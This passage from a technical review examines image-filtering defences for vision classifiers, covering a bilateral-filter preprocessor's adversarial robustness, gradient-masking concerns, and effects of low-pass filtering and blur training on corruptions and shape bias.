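| WRN-28-10, none, longer training | 20 million | 90.12% | 64.40% | – |
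| WRN-28-10, 20/80, longer training | 20 million | 90.52% | 73.08% | 70.9% |
| WRN-82-12, none (published result) | 150 million | 93.04% | 71.41% | – |
| WRN-82-12, 20/100 | 50 million | 90.12% | 74.32% | 73.00% |

The networks without the preprocessor have no randomness to average over, so the fairest comparison is their ordinary AutoAttack score against the defended version's EoT score. The gain is then 2 to 6.5 points, compared with 7 to 9 points under ordinary AutoAttack. For the WRN-28-10 with longer training, robust accuracy rose from 64.40% to 70.9%, and clean accuracy also rose slightly.

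That 64.40% baseline is low, though. RobustBench lists two networks of the same design, also trained with 20 million synthetic images, at 67.31% and 67.73%. Compared with the better of these, the preprocessor adds about 3 points of robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by 1.6 points. Stalder and colleagues noticed that their reproductions fell short of published results but could not explain why. They suggest that the preprocessor might do even better with the original training code, which is possible but untested. They were also unable to repeat the training runs, so we don't know how much these scores vary by chance.

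Stalder and colleagues' largest network scored 74.32% under AutoAttack, above the earlier best of 73.71%, but only 73.00% with EoT. Its clean accuracy was 90.12%, against 93.68% for the earlier best, so it made about 60% more errors on ordinary images. Compared with the published WRN-82-12, its EoT score was 1.6 points higher and its clean accuracy 2.9 points lower. They attribute most of the clean accuracy loss to using a third of the synthetic data and to small differences in training.

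The stronger claim is that the preprocessor reduces training computation. The new network has about half the parameters of the previous best and needed roughly a third of the training epochs, a sixth of the synthetic images and 35% of the computation. From trend lines fitted to their own and earlier results, Stalder and colleagues estimate that the preprocessor cuts the training computation needed for a given robust accuracy to between 15% and 50% of what it would otherwise be. These estimates rely on ordinary AutoAttack. At the largest network's score, the trend lines give a reduction by a factor of about 2.6, or about 1.9 with the EoT score instead.

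The advantage also shrinks as networks and training runs get bigger. The researchers suggest this may be because robust accuracy is approaching a ceiling of about 90%, which they think applies to people too, or because large networks learn something similar to the preprocessor by themselves. In the second case, the preprocessor would mainly speed up training.

The biggest gap in the evidence is the lack of adversarially trained networks that use noise alone or the filter alone. On Imagenet10, noise alone did as well as the combination, and the same could be true here. The best sign that the filter contributes is that the EoT score rose from 63.68% to 67.2% when the same WRN-28-10 used 20/80 passes instead of 10/50. More passes smooth the image more, but they also make the attacker's gradient computation longer and less reliable.

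### Standing on RobustBench

The abstract of the CVPR paper by Stalder and colleagues ranks the defence second under AutoAttack and third overall. They placed it in the table themselves, and their placement matches the April 2026 copy of the ranking, which predates the paper. Under AutoAttack, only MeanSparse (75.28%) would rank above it. By each defence's lowest known score, both the leader (73.71%) and MeanSparse (73.10%) would be ahead of its 73.00%.

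However, *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) excludes any system whose output involves randomness, because such defences often make gradient attacks harder without making the classifier much more robust. This defence would therefore not qualify for an official place. No independent team seems to have published a re-test.

MeanSparse adds an operation to the leader's already trained network, which seemed to raise robust accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.6 points. In a re-test, attacks that used BPDA to get around the operation lowered the score from 75.28% to 73.10%, less than the network had without it. Adding the operation to another network appeared to gain one point, but the re-test put the score two points below the original. The preprocessor's gains on the largest network are similar in size to these apparent gains.

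### How much of the gain is gradient masking

Stalder and colleagues' adversarially trained networks did surprisingly well against attacks absent from training, such as ℓ2 attacks and budgets above 8/255. They suspect that some of this gain arises because the bilateral filter makes the gradient less useful to the attacker. To avoid this problem, they built TABPDA ("true average BPDA"), which computes perturbations on filtered images without added noise. Under TABPDA, the large extra advantage at bigger budgets disappeared. At the standard budget, the preprocessor still improved accuracy by at least 5.5 points under every attack in that comparison, including TABPDA, and they conclude that a substantial part of the gain is real.

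TABPDA is probably too weak to support that conclusion. Although it is a tailored attack, it was less effective on Imagenet10 than the standard APGD and EoT attacks against all five networks, including the undefended one. Its results therefore give only a loose upper bound on robustness.

Stalder and colleagues' main shortcut, computing the attack on clean images, is also inexact. They reason that the noise averages to zero, so a filtered clean image is the average output of the whole preprocessor. This is true of a Gaussian blur but not of the bilateral filter, which is nonlinear. With their CIFAR-10 noise, neighbouring pixels typically differ by 0.25 in each colour, while σr is only 0.05 to 0.1, so the filter treats much of the noise as edges and smooths far less than it would on a clean image. A faint perturbation that the filter would erase from a clean image may therefore survive in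 a noisy one, and an attack computed on clean images would miss it.

The number of filter passes is another reason for caution. To compute an exact gradient, the attacker must work backwards through 50 to 100 nonlinear steps, and Athalye and colleagues describe such long chains as one cause of gradient masking. Training used only 10 or 20 passes, so the networks also never learned from attacks on the full system. Stalder and colleagues write that gradient masking hinders the PGD attack used in training, and suggest replacing PGD with something like TABPDA. One could check for masking by computing the attack through 10 or 20 passes, where the gradient is more reliable, and then testing it on the system with 100. AutoAttack's gradient-free attack offers some reassurance, but random outputs also make that kind of search less reliable.

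Evaluators have overestimated random defences before. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, repeated attacks on five of them without averaging over the randomness. They used smaller steps for three of the five, and also more steps for two of those three. All five attacks still succeeded at least 96% of the time. A long attack averages out weak randomness by itself. The noise in this preprocessor is much stronger, which fits the large difference EoT made on the small network. But a test with 50 steps and two draws is still short. The original evaluation of one of the five defences used 100 steps with 1,000 draws at each.

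Gao and colleagues fine-tuned real networks on randomly transformed images and saw the same trade-off as in the toy classifier with random shifts. The defence protected less once the network had learned to ignore the randomness. Training with noise may have other benefits, but this effect is a drawback.

Random noise also gives an advantage to attackers who can try repeatedly. If a perturbed image fools the system on 10% of noise draws, there is an 88% chance that at least one of 20 attempts will succeed. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) recommends avoiding randomness wherever possible for this reason, and because it makes defences harder to evaluate. A robust accuracy of 73%, measured with one answer per image, would overstate the protection of a system that lets people resubmit the same image.

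### Smoothing inside the network

Other researchers have applied smoothing between a network's layers instead of to the input image. Their designs use no randomness, which makes the results easier to trust.

Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, noticed that a perturbation too faint to see in an image produces strong, scattered activity in the network's feature maps. They added four denoising blocks to ResNet-152 and trained it adversarially on ImageNet. Each block smooths the feature maps, passes the result through a small learned layer, and adds it back to the unsmoothed maps. The learned layer can therefore adjust how much smoothing the network uses.

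The best version used non-local means. Against attacks with a budget of 16/255 that targeted a randomly chosen wrong label, it raised accuracy from 52.5% to 55.7% under 10 steps of PGD and from 39.2% to 42.6% under 2,000 steps. The attacker computed gradients through the blocks. This gain is much better evidence than BFNet's improvement because it lasted for 2,000 steps, while BFNet's was measured under 20.

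Clean accuracy rose too, from 62.32% to 65.30%, so part of the improvement may come from the network being more accurate in general. Under the longest attack, the network without the blocks kept about 63% of its correct labels, and the network with them kept about 65%. The blocks made no difference to clean accuracy in networks with ordinary training.

Xie and colleagues also tested blocks with the learned layer but no smoothing. Bilateral, median and plain averaging filters all did better than these unsmoothed blocks against attacks with full knowledge of the network. Against five attacks from an earlier competition, which did not have access to the network, the three local filters scored 43.6% to 44.4%, about the same as the 44.1% without smoothing, while non-local means reached 46.4%. Smoothing without the learned layer gave 52.1% accuracy under 10 steps of PGD, slightly below the network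 with no blocks.

Bu, Huang and Cui (2023), in *Towards Building More Robust Models with Frequency Bias*, used a Gaussian low-pass filter instead. Their module splits a feature map x into a smoothed version x̂ and the remaining fine detail, and recombines them with a weight α:

output = α · x̂ + (1 − α) · (x − x̂)

The network learns α for each channel, but only between 0.5 and 1, so it can never favour fine detail. Bu and colleagues added the module to several kinds of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a ten-category subset of ImageNet. It raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.4 to 2.8 points. Clean accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell, by as much as 2.3 points. A lower cutoff frequency generally gave more robustness and less clean accuracy. With a fixed cutoff, reducing it to a quarter of its highest setting raised accuracy under AutoAttack by about one point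 and lowered clean accuracy by about two.

One paper argues that smoothing the features is better than smoothing the input, because filtering the input permanently removes detail. Its feature-smoothing module reached 55.18% accuracy under AutoAttack and 85.15% on clean images, compared with 54.35% and 81.09% for the best earlier method that filtered the input. The two systems also differed in other parts of their training, so input filtering does not necessarily explain the four-point difference in clean accuracy.

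A control in the same study makes the low-pass filter look less important. When α is 0.5, the formula gives half of x, with no smoothing. A ResNet-18 with α fixed at this value had 53.91% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD. It had 54.23% with α fixed at 0.9, which strongly favours low frequencies, and 54.75% with learned weights. The ablation seems to use the TRADES version of the network, which scored 52.53% without the module. If so, more than half of the module's 2.2-point gain appeared when it did no filtering.

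## Clean accuracy and common corruptions

A filter changes every image a classifier receives, and most of those images do not come from an attacker. The resulting loss of accuracy depends on how much the network uses fine detail for ordinary recognition, and on what happens when fog, noise or compression damages the coarse content that the filter leaves.

### What networks get from high frequencies

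Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, took the Fourier transform of each colour channel and split each image into two, one made from the frequencies within a radius r of zero and the other from the rest. With r = 12, the low-frequency version of a CIFAR-10 picture keeps waves of up to 12 cycles per image and looks almost the same as the original to a person. People can barely make out anything in the high-frequency version.

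A ResNet-18 correctly labelled the original and high-frequency versions of eight selected pictures, including a frog, a ship and a cat, but mislabelled the low-frequency versions. Because the pictures were selected, they can't be used to estimate how often this happens, but they establish that a network can base its answer on detail that people hardly see.

Wang and colleagues derive a trade-off between accuracy and robustness from cases where a network labels an image x correctly but gives its low-frequency version a different label, while a person labels both the same. If the perturbation budget is large enough to turn x into its low-frequency version, an attacker can fool the network just by blurring x, so the network can't be both accurate and robust on x.

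The argument is valid, but it applies only to a particular trained network that gives the two versions different labels. It also requires a large budget. In the earlier row of pixels, a mild Gaussian blur changed the dark pixel at the edge by 0.13, or 34/255, which is about four times the usual limit of 8/255. The argument doesn't rule out a network that is accurate and robust at that limit.

Networks trained only on the low frequencies of images classified unfiltered test images with 61.7% accuracy at r = 4, which keeps about 5% of the frequencies, and 77.1% at r = 16, which removes only the corners of the spectrum. The ordinary network reached 85.6%. Networks trained only on the high frequencies reached between 9% and 20% on unfiltered images, where guessing gives 10%.

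These figures understate how useful each part of the spectrum is, because every network was tested on a kind of image it had not been trained on. Yin and colleagues filtered both the training and the test images. Their ImageNet networks classified more than 30% of images correctly when the images looked like blobs of colour, and more than 50% when only nearly invisible high-frequency detail remained. Both ends of the spectrum help to identify objects, so removing either should reduce accuracy somewhat.

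Wang and colleagues also tried to make a trained network ignore fine detail by smoothing the small grids of weights, or kernels, in its first layer. They added to each weight the sum of its eight neighbours multiplied by a factor ρ, without any retraining. The strongest setting, ρ = 1, gave these results on CIFAR-10:

| Network | Clean | FGSM, 8/255 | PGD, 8/255 | PGD, 23/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
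| Ordinary | 85.6% | 10.7% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Ordinary, smoothed | 63.1% | 17.1% | 8.6% | 7.8% |
| Adversarially trained | 70.7% | 43.5% | 40.3% | 3.8% |
| Adversarially trained, smoothed | 63.8% | 35.6% | 33.7% | 13.1% |

Smoothing lowered the ordinary network's clean accuracy by 22 percentage points. It raised the network's accuracy under PGD, but to less than a classifier would get by always predicting the same class. It made the adversarially trained network less accurate under attack at the perturbation budget used in training, and more accurate only at a much larger budget. Part of the loss in clean accuracy may come from the smoothing formula, which doesn't rescale the weights, so with ρ = 1 a kernel of nine equal weights becomes nine times as strong. Wang and colleagues conclude that robust networks tend to have smooth kernels, but that smooth kernels don't always make a network robust.

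Fine detail seems to matter for detecting objects as well as classifying them. When Wang and colleagues gave an object detector images containing only frequencies up to r = 128, its average precision fell from 35.6% to 27.5%. They suggest that detection worsens most for small objects. But in 1,684 of the 5,000 images, the detector did better on some objects after filtering, for no reason a person could see.

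### Image size, filter width and retraining

The same blur removes coarser content from a smaller picture, so how much it lowers accuracy depends on image size. A blur with σ = 1 leaves the tabby's stripes almost intact in a photograph 224 pixels wide, but keeps only 2% of their strength if the photograph is first shrunk to 32 pixels. The order of blurring and shrinking matters for the same reason. *Revisiting the Role of Foundation Models in Cell-Level Histopathological Image Analysis* (2026) blurs pictures of cells either before or after shrinking them to 40 by 40 pixels, and has to correct the blur width before comparing the two.

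Filters are therefore easier to compare by the number of cycles per image they keep. In both training and testing, Yin and colleagues put a low-pass filter in front of their networks that kept a central square of the spectrum, 15 frequencies wide for CIFAR-10 and 45 for ImageNet. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) blurred test images for a large OpenCLIP network trained on about two billion captioned pictures, without retraining it. The table adds two results from earlier sections.

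| Test | Highest frequency kept, in cycles per image | Retrained? | Accuracy without filter | Accuracy with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 7 | Yes | 96.3% | 92.4% |
| Yin and colleagues, ImageNet | 22 | Yes | 76.2% | 70.8% |
| MobileNetV1, ImageNet | 65 | Yes | 73.2% | 72.1% |
| Inception-v3, 1,000 photographs | 65 | No | 95.6% | 85.5% |
| Wolff and colleagues, distorted photographs | 17 (at half strength) | No | 78% | 72% |

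The two filters with a cutoff of 65 cycles per image give the clearest evidence on retraining. MobileNetV1 lost about one percentage point of accuracy after training on filtered images, while Inception-v3 lost ten without such training. The networks and photographs differ, but most of Inception-v3's loss probably came from the unfamiliar look of the filtered images rather than from missing information. A much lower cutoff removes information that retraining can't restore, as MobileNetV1's 15-point loss at 15 cycles per image showed.

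OpenCLIP's accuracy fell by only six points under a fairly strong blur, without retraining. Its task was fairly easy, though, because it chose among 16 broad categories such as dog and car, which depend less on fine detail than breeds of dog do. Many of the test images were also already distorted. Shrinking the images to 64 by 64 pixels and enlarging them again, which keeps frequencies up to 32 cycles per image, lowered accuracy by three points.

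The bilateral filter also lowered clean accuracy by several points in the earlier tests, even though it keeps edges sharp. Noise and filtering together lowered the accuracy of Stalder and colleagues' smallest adversarially trained network by only about one point, perhaps because adversarial training had already made the network rely less on fine detail.

### Noise improves and fog gets worse

Common corruptions also differ in frequency. Random noise is spread evenly over the spectrum, so it has far more high-frequency content than a photograph. Fog and reduced contrast mostly change the low frequencies. Yin and colleagues used this difference to explain why some kinds of training make classifiers more accurate on noisy images but less accurate on foggy ones.

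They ran their single-wave test on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, at a fixed strength and for every frequency and direction, to compare the ordinary network with one trained on images with added Gaussian noise and one trained adversarially. Noise training and adversarial training both made the network much less sensitive to high frequencies but slightly more sensitive to the very lowest. When they instead added random noise containing only the lowest few frequencies, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as either of the others.

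Results on CIFAR-10-C, the CIFAR-10 version of ImageNet-C, fit this pattern. Accuracy under shot noise, the grain seen in photographs taken in poor light, rose from 67.7% to 92.3% with noise training and to 82.8% with adversarial training. Accuracy fell from 90.0% to 71.9% and 72.6% respectively in fog, and from 82.3% to 57.0% and 77.0% at low contrast.

Adversarial training raised average accuracy over all 15 corruptions from 77.3% to 81.0%, but it also raised mean corruption error from the ordinary network's 100 to 108. Mean corruption error divides the error rate on each corruption by the ordinary network's, so it gives more weight to corruptions on which the ordinary network made few mistakes, such as fog and brightness changes.

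The low-pass filter gave the following results, averaged over five levels of severity. The ImageNet test covered 12 corruptions.

| Corruption | CIFAR-10, no filter | CIFAR-10, low-pass | ImageNet, no filter | ImageNet, low-pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | 92.4% | 76.2% | 70.8% |
| Brightness | 94.9% | 90.0% | 69.8% | 62.1% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 69.2% | 44.5% | 34.7% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 81.9% | 57.2% | 40.3% |
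| Snow | 85.1% | 86.9% | – | – |
| Defocus blur | 84.6% | 90.6% | 50.2% | 58.0% |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7% | 89.3% | – | – |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 87.7% | 41.9% | 60.0% |
| Motion blur | 80.8% | 86.1% | – | – |
| Zoom blur | 80.5% | 89.9% | 36.6% | 41.8% |
| Elastic distortion | 86.0% | 88.4% | 56.4% | 62.1% |
| Pixelation | 73.2% | 91.6% | 58.3% | 67.9% |
| JPEG compression | 80.1% | 84.1% | 66.3% | 56.9% |
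| Gaussian noise | – | – | 44.9% | 49.0% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 74.5% | 42.9% | 48.9% |
| Speckle noise | 70.4% | 75.0% | – | – |
| Impulse noise | 54.3% | 60.0% | 42.1% | 47.4% |
| Average of corruptions | 77.3% | 83.0% | 50.9% | 52.4% |

On ImageNet, the filter raised average accuracy across the corruptions by 1.5 points but lowered accuracy on clean images by 5.4 points, so it reduces overall accuracy if most images are undamaged. Accuracy on foggy images fell by 17 points.

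The largest gains were on blur and pixelation, because these corruptions mostly remove or scramble detail that the filter removes anyway. The network therefore receives much the same input from a clean image as from a blurred one.

Filtering helps surprisingly little against noise. The ImageNet filter keeps only 4% of the frequency components, so it removes about 96% of the energy of noise spread evenly across them. Yet accuracy under Gaussian noise rose by only four points, to 49.0%, while training on noisy images raised it to 69.6%. The network that received the filtered images had probably become more sensitive to the remaining frequencies, as MobileNetV1 seemed to have done when it was attacked after training on low frequencies.

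On JPEG-compressed images, the filter helped on CIFAR-10 and hurt on ImageNet, so JPEG compression does not fit a simple division into high and low frequencies. Strong compression also rounds the coefficients of some fairly low frequencies. The lowest nonzero frequency in an 8-pixel block is 14 cycles per image in a 224-pixel photograph, well within the range that the ImageNet filter keeps.

Yin and colleagues found another limit to their explanation when they trained a network on noise with the same average spectrum as fog. The network became less sensitive to low-frequency waves but did worse on fog itself, with accuracy at the highest severity falling from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies fairly easily, but not low ones, because most of the content of natural images is in the low frequencies.

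More varied training avoided most of these losses. The team tested AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image transformations, without its brightness and contrast changes to keep the test fair. It still raised average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C to 86.1% and clean accuracy to 96.9%. On foggy images, it was 13 points more accurate than the low-pass filter. For common corruptions alone, there seems to be little reason to prefer a fixed filter.

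Edge-preserving filters can also make a classifier less robust to common corruptions. When Hendrycks and Dietterich applied non-local means to images before an ordinary ResNet-50, its mean corruption error on ImageNet-C rose from 76.7 to 82.1. Evening out local contrast instead, and training the network for five more epochs, lowered the error from 76.7 to 74.5 and slightly improved clean accuracy.

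### Combining two specialised networks

When fog damages the coarse content of an image, a single network that ignores fine detail has no other information to use. Saikia, Schmid and Brox (2021), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models*, trained two networks with different weaknesses and averaged their predictions.

Their "high-frequency expert" withstands high-frequency damage. It relies less on fine detail, so it resembles a network behind a low-pass filter. Its training penalised total variation in the first layer's feature maps, as the most robust version of BlurNet did. It was then trained further on noisy and blurred images, while the "low-frequency expert" was trained further on images with altered contrast. Both started from a ResNet-50 recipe that already used many kinds of distorted images.

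| Network | Clean error | Mean corruption error |
|---|---|---|
| Starting recipe | 24.2% | 53.6 |
| High-frequency expert alone | 26.4% | 52.6 |
| Low-frequency expert alone | 23.4% | 52.8 |
| Two networks from the starting recipe | 24.0% | 51.9 |
| Both experts | 22.7% | 47.9 |

The pair of experts avoided the high-frequency expert's loss of clean accuracy and did better than either expert alone on corrupted images. Compared with two networks trained with the starting recipe, the pair had lower errors on noise and contrast, the same error on fog, and higher errors on motion blur and zoom blur.

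However, much of the improvement comes from the extra training images. In a smaller test with 100 ImageNet categories, two ordinary networks had an average error of 39.1% on corrupted images, compared with 25.9% for the two experts. When Saikia and colleagues gave both ordinary networks all the extra noise, blur and contrast changes, the error fell to 29.0%. Specialisation therefore accounts for about three percentage points of the 13-point reduction, but it raised clean error from 11.0% to 11.7%.

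The advantage also appeared on real photographs of road traffic in bad weather. The experts' error was 17.7% in fog and 10.6% in snow, compared with 19.0% and 13.5% for two networks trained with the starting recipe. Running two networks takes twice as much computation as running one. None of these tests included an attacker.

### Newer networks and other kinds of picture

Recent studies mostly train networks to prefer low frequencies instead of filtering the input at inference. Their gains on corruptions are small or uneven. *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025) trains a network to respond similarly to an image and its blurred copy. This helped with pixelation, but accuracy on noisy images fell by 1.91 points and overall accuracy on corrupted images rose by only 0.27%. In *Frequency Regularization* (2025), a penalty on large weights made a network rely more on low frequencies. The network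 handled low resolution better, but its performance fell faster as noise increased, contrary to what the results with noise training would suggest.

Vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, show similar limits. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) gave one further training on blurred images. The network got better at recognising blurred images, with no benefit or harm on noisy ones.

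The order of training also affects accuracy. In *FastDINOv2*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a vision transformer on shrunken images for three quarters of the time and on full-size images for the rest. With altered contrast, its accuracy was 55.2%, compared with 51.5% for a network trained only on full-size images. Under Gaussian noise, its accuracy was lower, at 29.6% compared with 32.1%. The transformer saw fine detail last and seems to have come to rely on it more. A low-pass filter at the input has the opposite effects, lowering accuracy with altered contrast and raising it under Gaussian noise. Clean accuracy hardly changed when the first stage of training used images 112 pixels wide, but with 64 pixels it dropped from about 78% to 70.6%.

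Which frequencies a classifier needs also depends on what the images show. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied images of fabrics, types of ground and tissue under a microscope, where objects have no clear outline. They retrained a ResNet-50 after removing more and more frequencies from one end of the spectrum. Removing high frequencies had little effect on accuracy over most of the range. Removing a few of the lowest frequencies improved accuracy, for example from 84% to 88% on tissue images, and by up to 40% in simulated fog.

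Şirin and colleagues explain that the networks had been relying on shading and camera effects, which are easy to learn but predict the category poorly. Shrinking the images from 224 to 56 pixels made this worse. For types of ground, it raised the share of accuracy that depended on the lowest frequency band from 28% to 47%. A low-pass filter would keep these misleading cues, so a classifier for such images could keep its clean accuracy with the filter and still fail when the lighting changes.

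## Whether training on filtered images makes classifiers use shape

A network trained on blurred photographs may come to rely on the outlines of objects, but blurring also preserves colour and coarse texture. To find out which cues such networks use, several teams have trained networks of the same design with and without smoothed images, then tested both, mostly on sharp cue-conflict images. Blur raised shape bias by only a few percentage points in some of these experiments, but to more than 60% in another.

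### Blur compared with other changes to training images

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet, each time applying one type of change to a random half of the training images.

| Change to training images | Shape bias | Answers matching the shape | Answers matching the texture | Clean accuracy |
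|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% |
| Gaussian noise | 30.7% | 17.2% | 38.8% | 75.6% |
| Colour distortion | 25.8% | 15.3% | 44.2% | 76.9% |
| Gaussian blur | 25.2% | 14.1% | 41.7% | 75.8% |
| Sobel filter | 24.8% | 12.8% | 38.9% | 71.2% |

Blur raised shape bias by about six points and lowered clean accuracy by less than one point. The network still classified images by texture three times as often as by shape.

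The Sobel filter measures how quickly brightness changes from pixel to pixel, so it keeps edges and discards the slow variation that a blur would keep. It raised shape bias almost as much as the blur did. A higher shape bias is therefore not evidence that a network has switched to low frequencies.

Cropping affected classifiers' use of shape more than blur did. Standard ImageNet training cuts a random part out of each photograph, sometimes as little as 8% of its area, and enlarges it. Such a crop may show a cat's fur without its outline. When Hermann and colleagues cropped the centre of each photograph instead, shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, but clean accuracy fell to 70.7%.

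They then added the changes one after another. Colour distortion, blur and noise together gave a shape bias of 36.1%, about five points of it from blur, with 75.9% clean accuracy. Requiring crops to cover at least 64% of the photograph raised shape bias to 48.7%. Stronger changes and longer training raised it to 62.2%, with clean accuracy down to 71.1%. The last network was 30.5% accurate on sketches, compared with 22.4% for the ordinary one.

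Hermann and colleagues also trained networks on images whose shape and texture conflicted. The networks learned to report the shape about as easily as the texture, so texture bias seems to come mostly from the training images rather than the design of the network. Filtering those images could therefore plausibly change the bias.

### Weak and strong blur

Yoshihara, Fukiage and Nishida (2023), in *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans*, trained AlexNet on 40,517 photographs in 16 categories and blurred a random half of each batch with σ = 4. The network learned to recognise objects about as well as people over a wide range of blur. Its shape bias rose only slightly and stayed far below the human level.

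Training only on blurred images raised shape bias more, but it made the network much worse at classifying stylised images. A third network was trained on images that started blurred and gradually became sharp, as a baby's vision does, and its shape bias changed least.

Yoshihara and colleagues also tested whether the networks used the arrangement of an object's parts. They cut each photograph into square tiles and either shuffled the tiles, which destroys the layout, or covered every other tile with grey, which keeps the layout but hides half of the detail. People still recognise objects well in the partly covered photographs, but ordinary networks don't. Blur training didn't improve performance on these photographs, so the networks had learned to recognise blurred objects without making better use of their layout.

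The results were similar when the blur varied randomly between σ = 0 and σ = 4, and with other networks, including ResNet-50. With 1,000 categories instead of 16, blur had little effect on shape bias, but those networks' answers rarely matched either the shape or the texture.

The network's ability to recognise blurred images also depended partly on which categories had been blurred in training. When the team left one category unblurred during training, the network recognised blurred images of that category only 19% of the time, compared with 78% for the others and 6% for guessing. When they left half of the categories unblurred, accuracy on blurred images of those categories was 5%. A network that had learned to use shape in general should have done much better.

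Jang and Tong (2024), in *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, found a much larger effect. They trained eight network designs on all 1,000 ImageNet categories in three ways, the first using only sharp images. The "weak-blur" networks trained on 69% sharp images, with mostly mild blur in the rest, to imitate how often objects are out of focus in daily life. For the "strong-blur" networks, σ was 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 pixels with equal probability, so four fifths of the images were blurred.

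Training with weak blur raised shape bias slightly. Networks trained with strong blur chose the shape in more than 60% of the cases where their answer matched either the shape or the texture. Their layers responded most strongly to spatial frequencies that were lower than those favoured by layers in ordinary networks. Three vision transformers showed similar trends.

Several differences could explain why Jang and Tong found so much more than Yoshihara and colleagues:

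- **Strength of the blur.** At σ = 4, the tabby's stripes in a 224-pixel photograph keep 29% of their strength, so coarse texture is still available. At σ = 8 they keep less than 1%. Yoshihara and colleagues never went above σ = 4.
- **Cropping.** Yoshihara and colleagues cropped their training images at random, as Hermann and colleagues did in their blur test. Jang and Tong list only resizing, small rotations and mirror images.
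- **Colour.** Jang and Tong converted all training images to greyscale. A network that sees a heavily blurred grey picture has little left to use except the rough shape.
- **Training set.** Jang and Tong trained on the whole of ImageNet, about 30 times as many photographs.

The strength of the blur seems the most likely cause, because Jang and Tong's weak-blur networks changed only a little even though they shared the other three conditions. But cropping and colour may have made strong blur more effective, and neither team varied them separately.

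Jang and Tong describe the loss of ordinary performance as minimal. They also tested the networks on 19 kinds of image damage from ImageNet-C, without filtering the test images. Blur training significantly improved accuracy on 14 of them. Training with strong blur helped a great deal with noise and other kinds of blur, and also with pixelation and JPEG compression. It did not help with fog, frost, snow, brightness or low contrast. Yin and colleagues found a similar pattern for a low-pass filter in front of the network, except that their filter reduced ImageNet accuracy on compressed images.

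The gains against adversarial attacks were small. Under 15 steps of PGD with a max-norm budget of 0.001, the strong-blur networks averaged 19.6% accuracy and the ordinary ones 13.6%. With an ℓ2 budget of 1, the averages were 12.0% and 4.5%. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a max-norm budget of 0.001 is about a quarter of one 8-bit level and about a thirtieth of the usual 8/255. A network trained with strong blur can therefore mostly follow shape on cue-conflict images and still be very easy to attack.

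### A training schedule based on infant vision

Lu and colleagues achieved the largest increase in shape bias, using blur together with two other changes. They collected measurements of human eyesight from birth to age 25 and altered a network's training images to match its development. The images start out blurred, nearly colourless and with little faint detail, then gradually become normal. The blur is a Gaussian whose σ shrinks as visual acuity improves. Their formula gives a σ of about 9 for a 224-pixel image and a newborn's eyesight, taken as 20/600. The colour step mixes each image with a grey copy of itself.

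The contrast step works differently from a blur. It takes the Fourier transform of the image and deletes every wave whose power is below a threshold:

T = P_max · β · (1 − C) ÷ max(t ÷ λ, 1)

Here t is the simulated age in months, C is contrast sensitivity at that age on a scale from 0 to 1, and P_max is the power of the strongest wave in the image. The settings β and λ control how high the threshold starts and how quickly it falls. In the team's balanced schedule β is 0.0001, so for a newborn with C close to 0 the threshold is one ten-thousandth of P_max. Power is the square of amplitude, so any wave with less than 1% of the strongest wave's amplitude is removed. As C approaches 1, the threshold falls to zero and the whole image gets through.

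Unlike a blur, the threshold can keep the high frequencies of a strong edge and remove faint low-frequency shading. In practice, it still removes much more fine detail than coarse detail, because most fine detail in photographs is weak.

Lu and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories. Ordinary training gave a shape bias of 0.34 and 63.0% clean accuracy. The balanced schedule raised shape bias to 0.83 and lowered accuracy by 4.3 points. A version that moved through the stages twice as fast reached a shape bias of 0.70 and 65.0% accuracy, slightly above the ordinary network's, so a large rise in shape bias doesn't always lower accuracy. A slower version reached 0.90, which is within the human range. These scores are medians over the 16 shape categories, so they are not exactly comparable with scores that pool all images.

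To see which change mattered, the team trained networks with every combination of the three:

| Changes included in the schedule | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| None | 0.34 |
| Blur | 0.41 |
| Blur and colour | 0.44 |
| Contrast threshold | 0.73 |
| All three | 0.85 |

Most of these figures come from a single training run, but the gap between blur and contrast is too large to be due to chance. Blur alone added seven points, about as much as in the experiment by Hermann and colleagues, even though the blur started out very strong.

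The blur may have had little effect because it faded during training. Jang and Tong report that in their earlier work, networks trained on images that went from blurred to sharp soon lost the ability to recognise blurred objects, because fine detail is more useful for recognising sharp ones. Jang and Tong's strong-blur networks were trained on blurred images until the end. Lu and colleagues also gave all their networks, including the ordinary one, some blurred images as routine augmentation, so their comparison measures only the additional effect of the blur schedule.

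Lu and colleagues attribute the success of the contrast step to its keeping strong low-frequency waves, which carry an object's structure, and deleting weak ones, which carry mostly uniform texture. The step may also work because it affects more of the training than blurring does, since contrast sensitivity, as they note, matures more slowly than acuity. A blur that faded as slowly as the contrast step would be a useful comparison. They also tried multiplying each wave by an age-dependent sensitivity instead of deleting weak ones, which is closer to ordinary filtering. This gave similar shape bias, so a hard threshold may not be essential.

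The order of the stages also affected shape bias, which was lower when the team shuffled them randomly than when it kept their natural order. This is hard to reconcile with Yoshihara and colleagues, who found that mixing sharp and blurred images worked better than a gradual change, although they used only blur.

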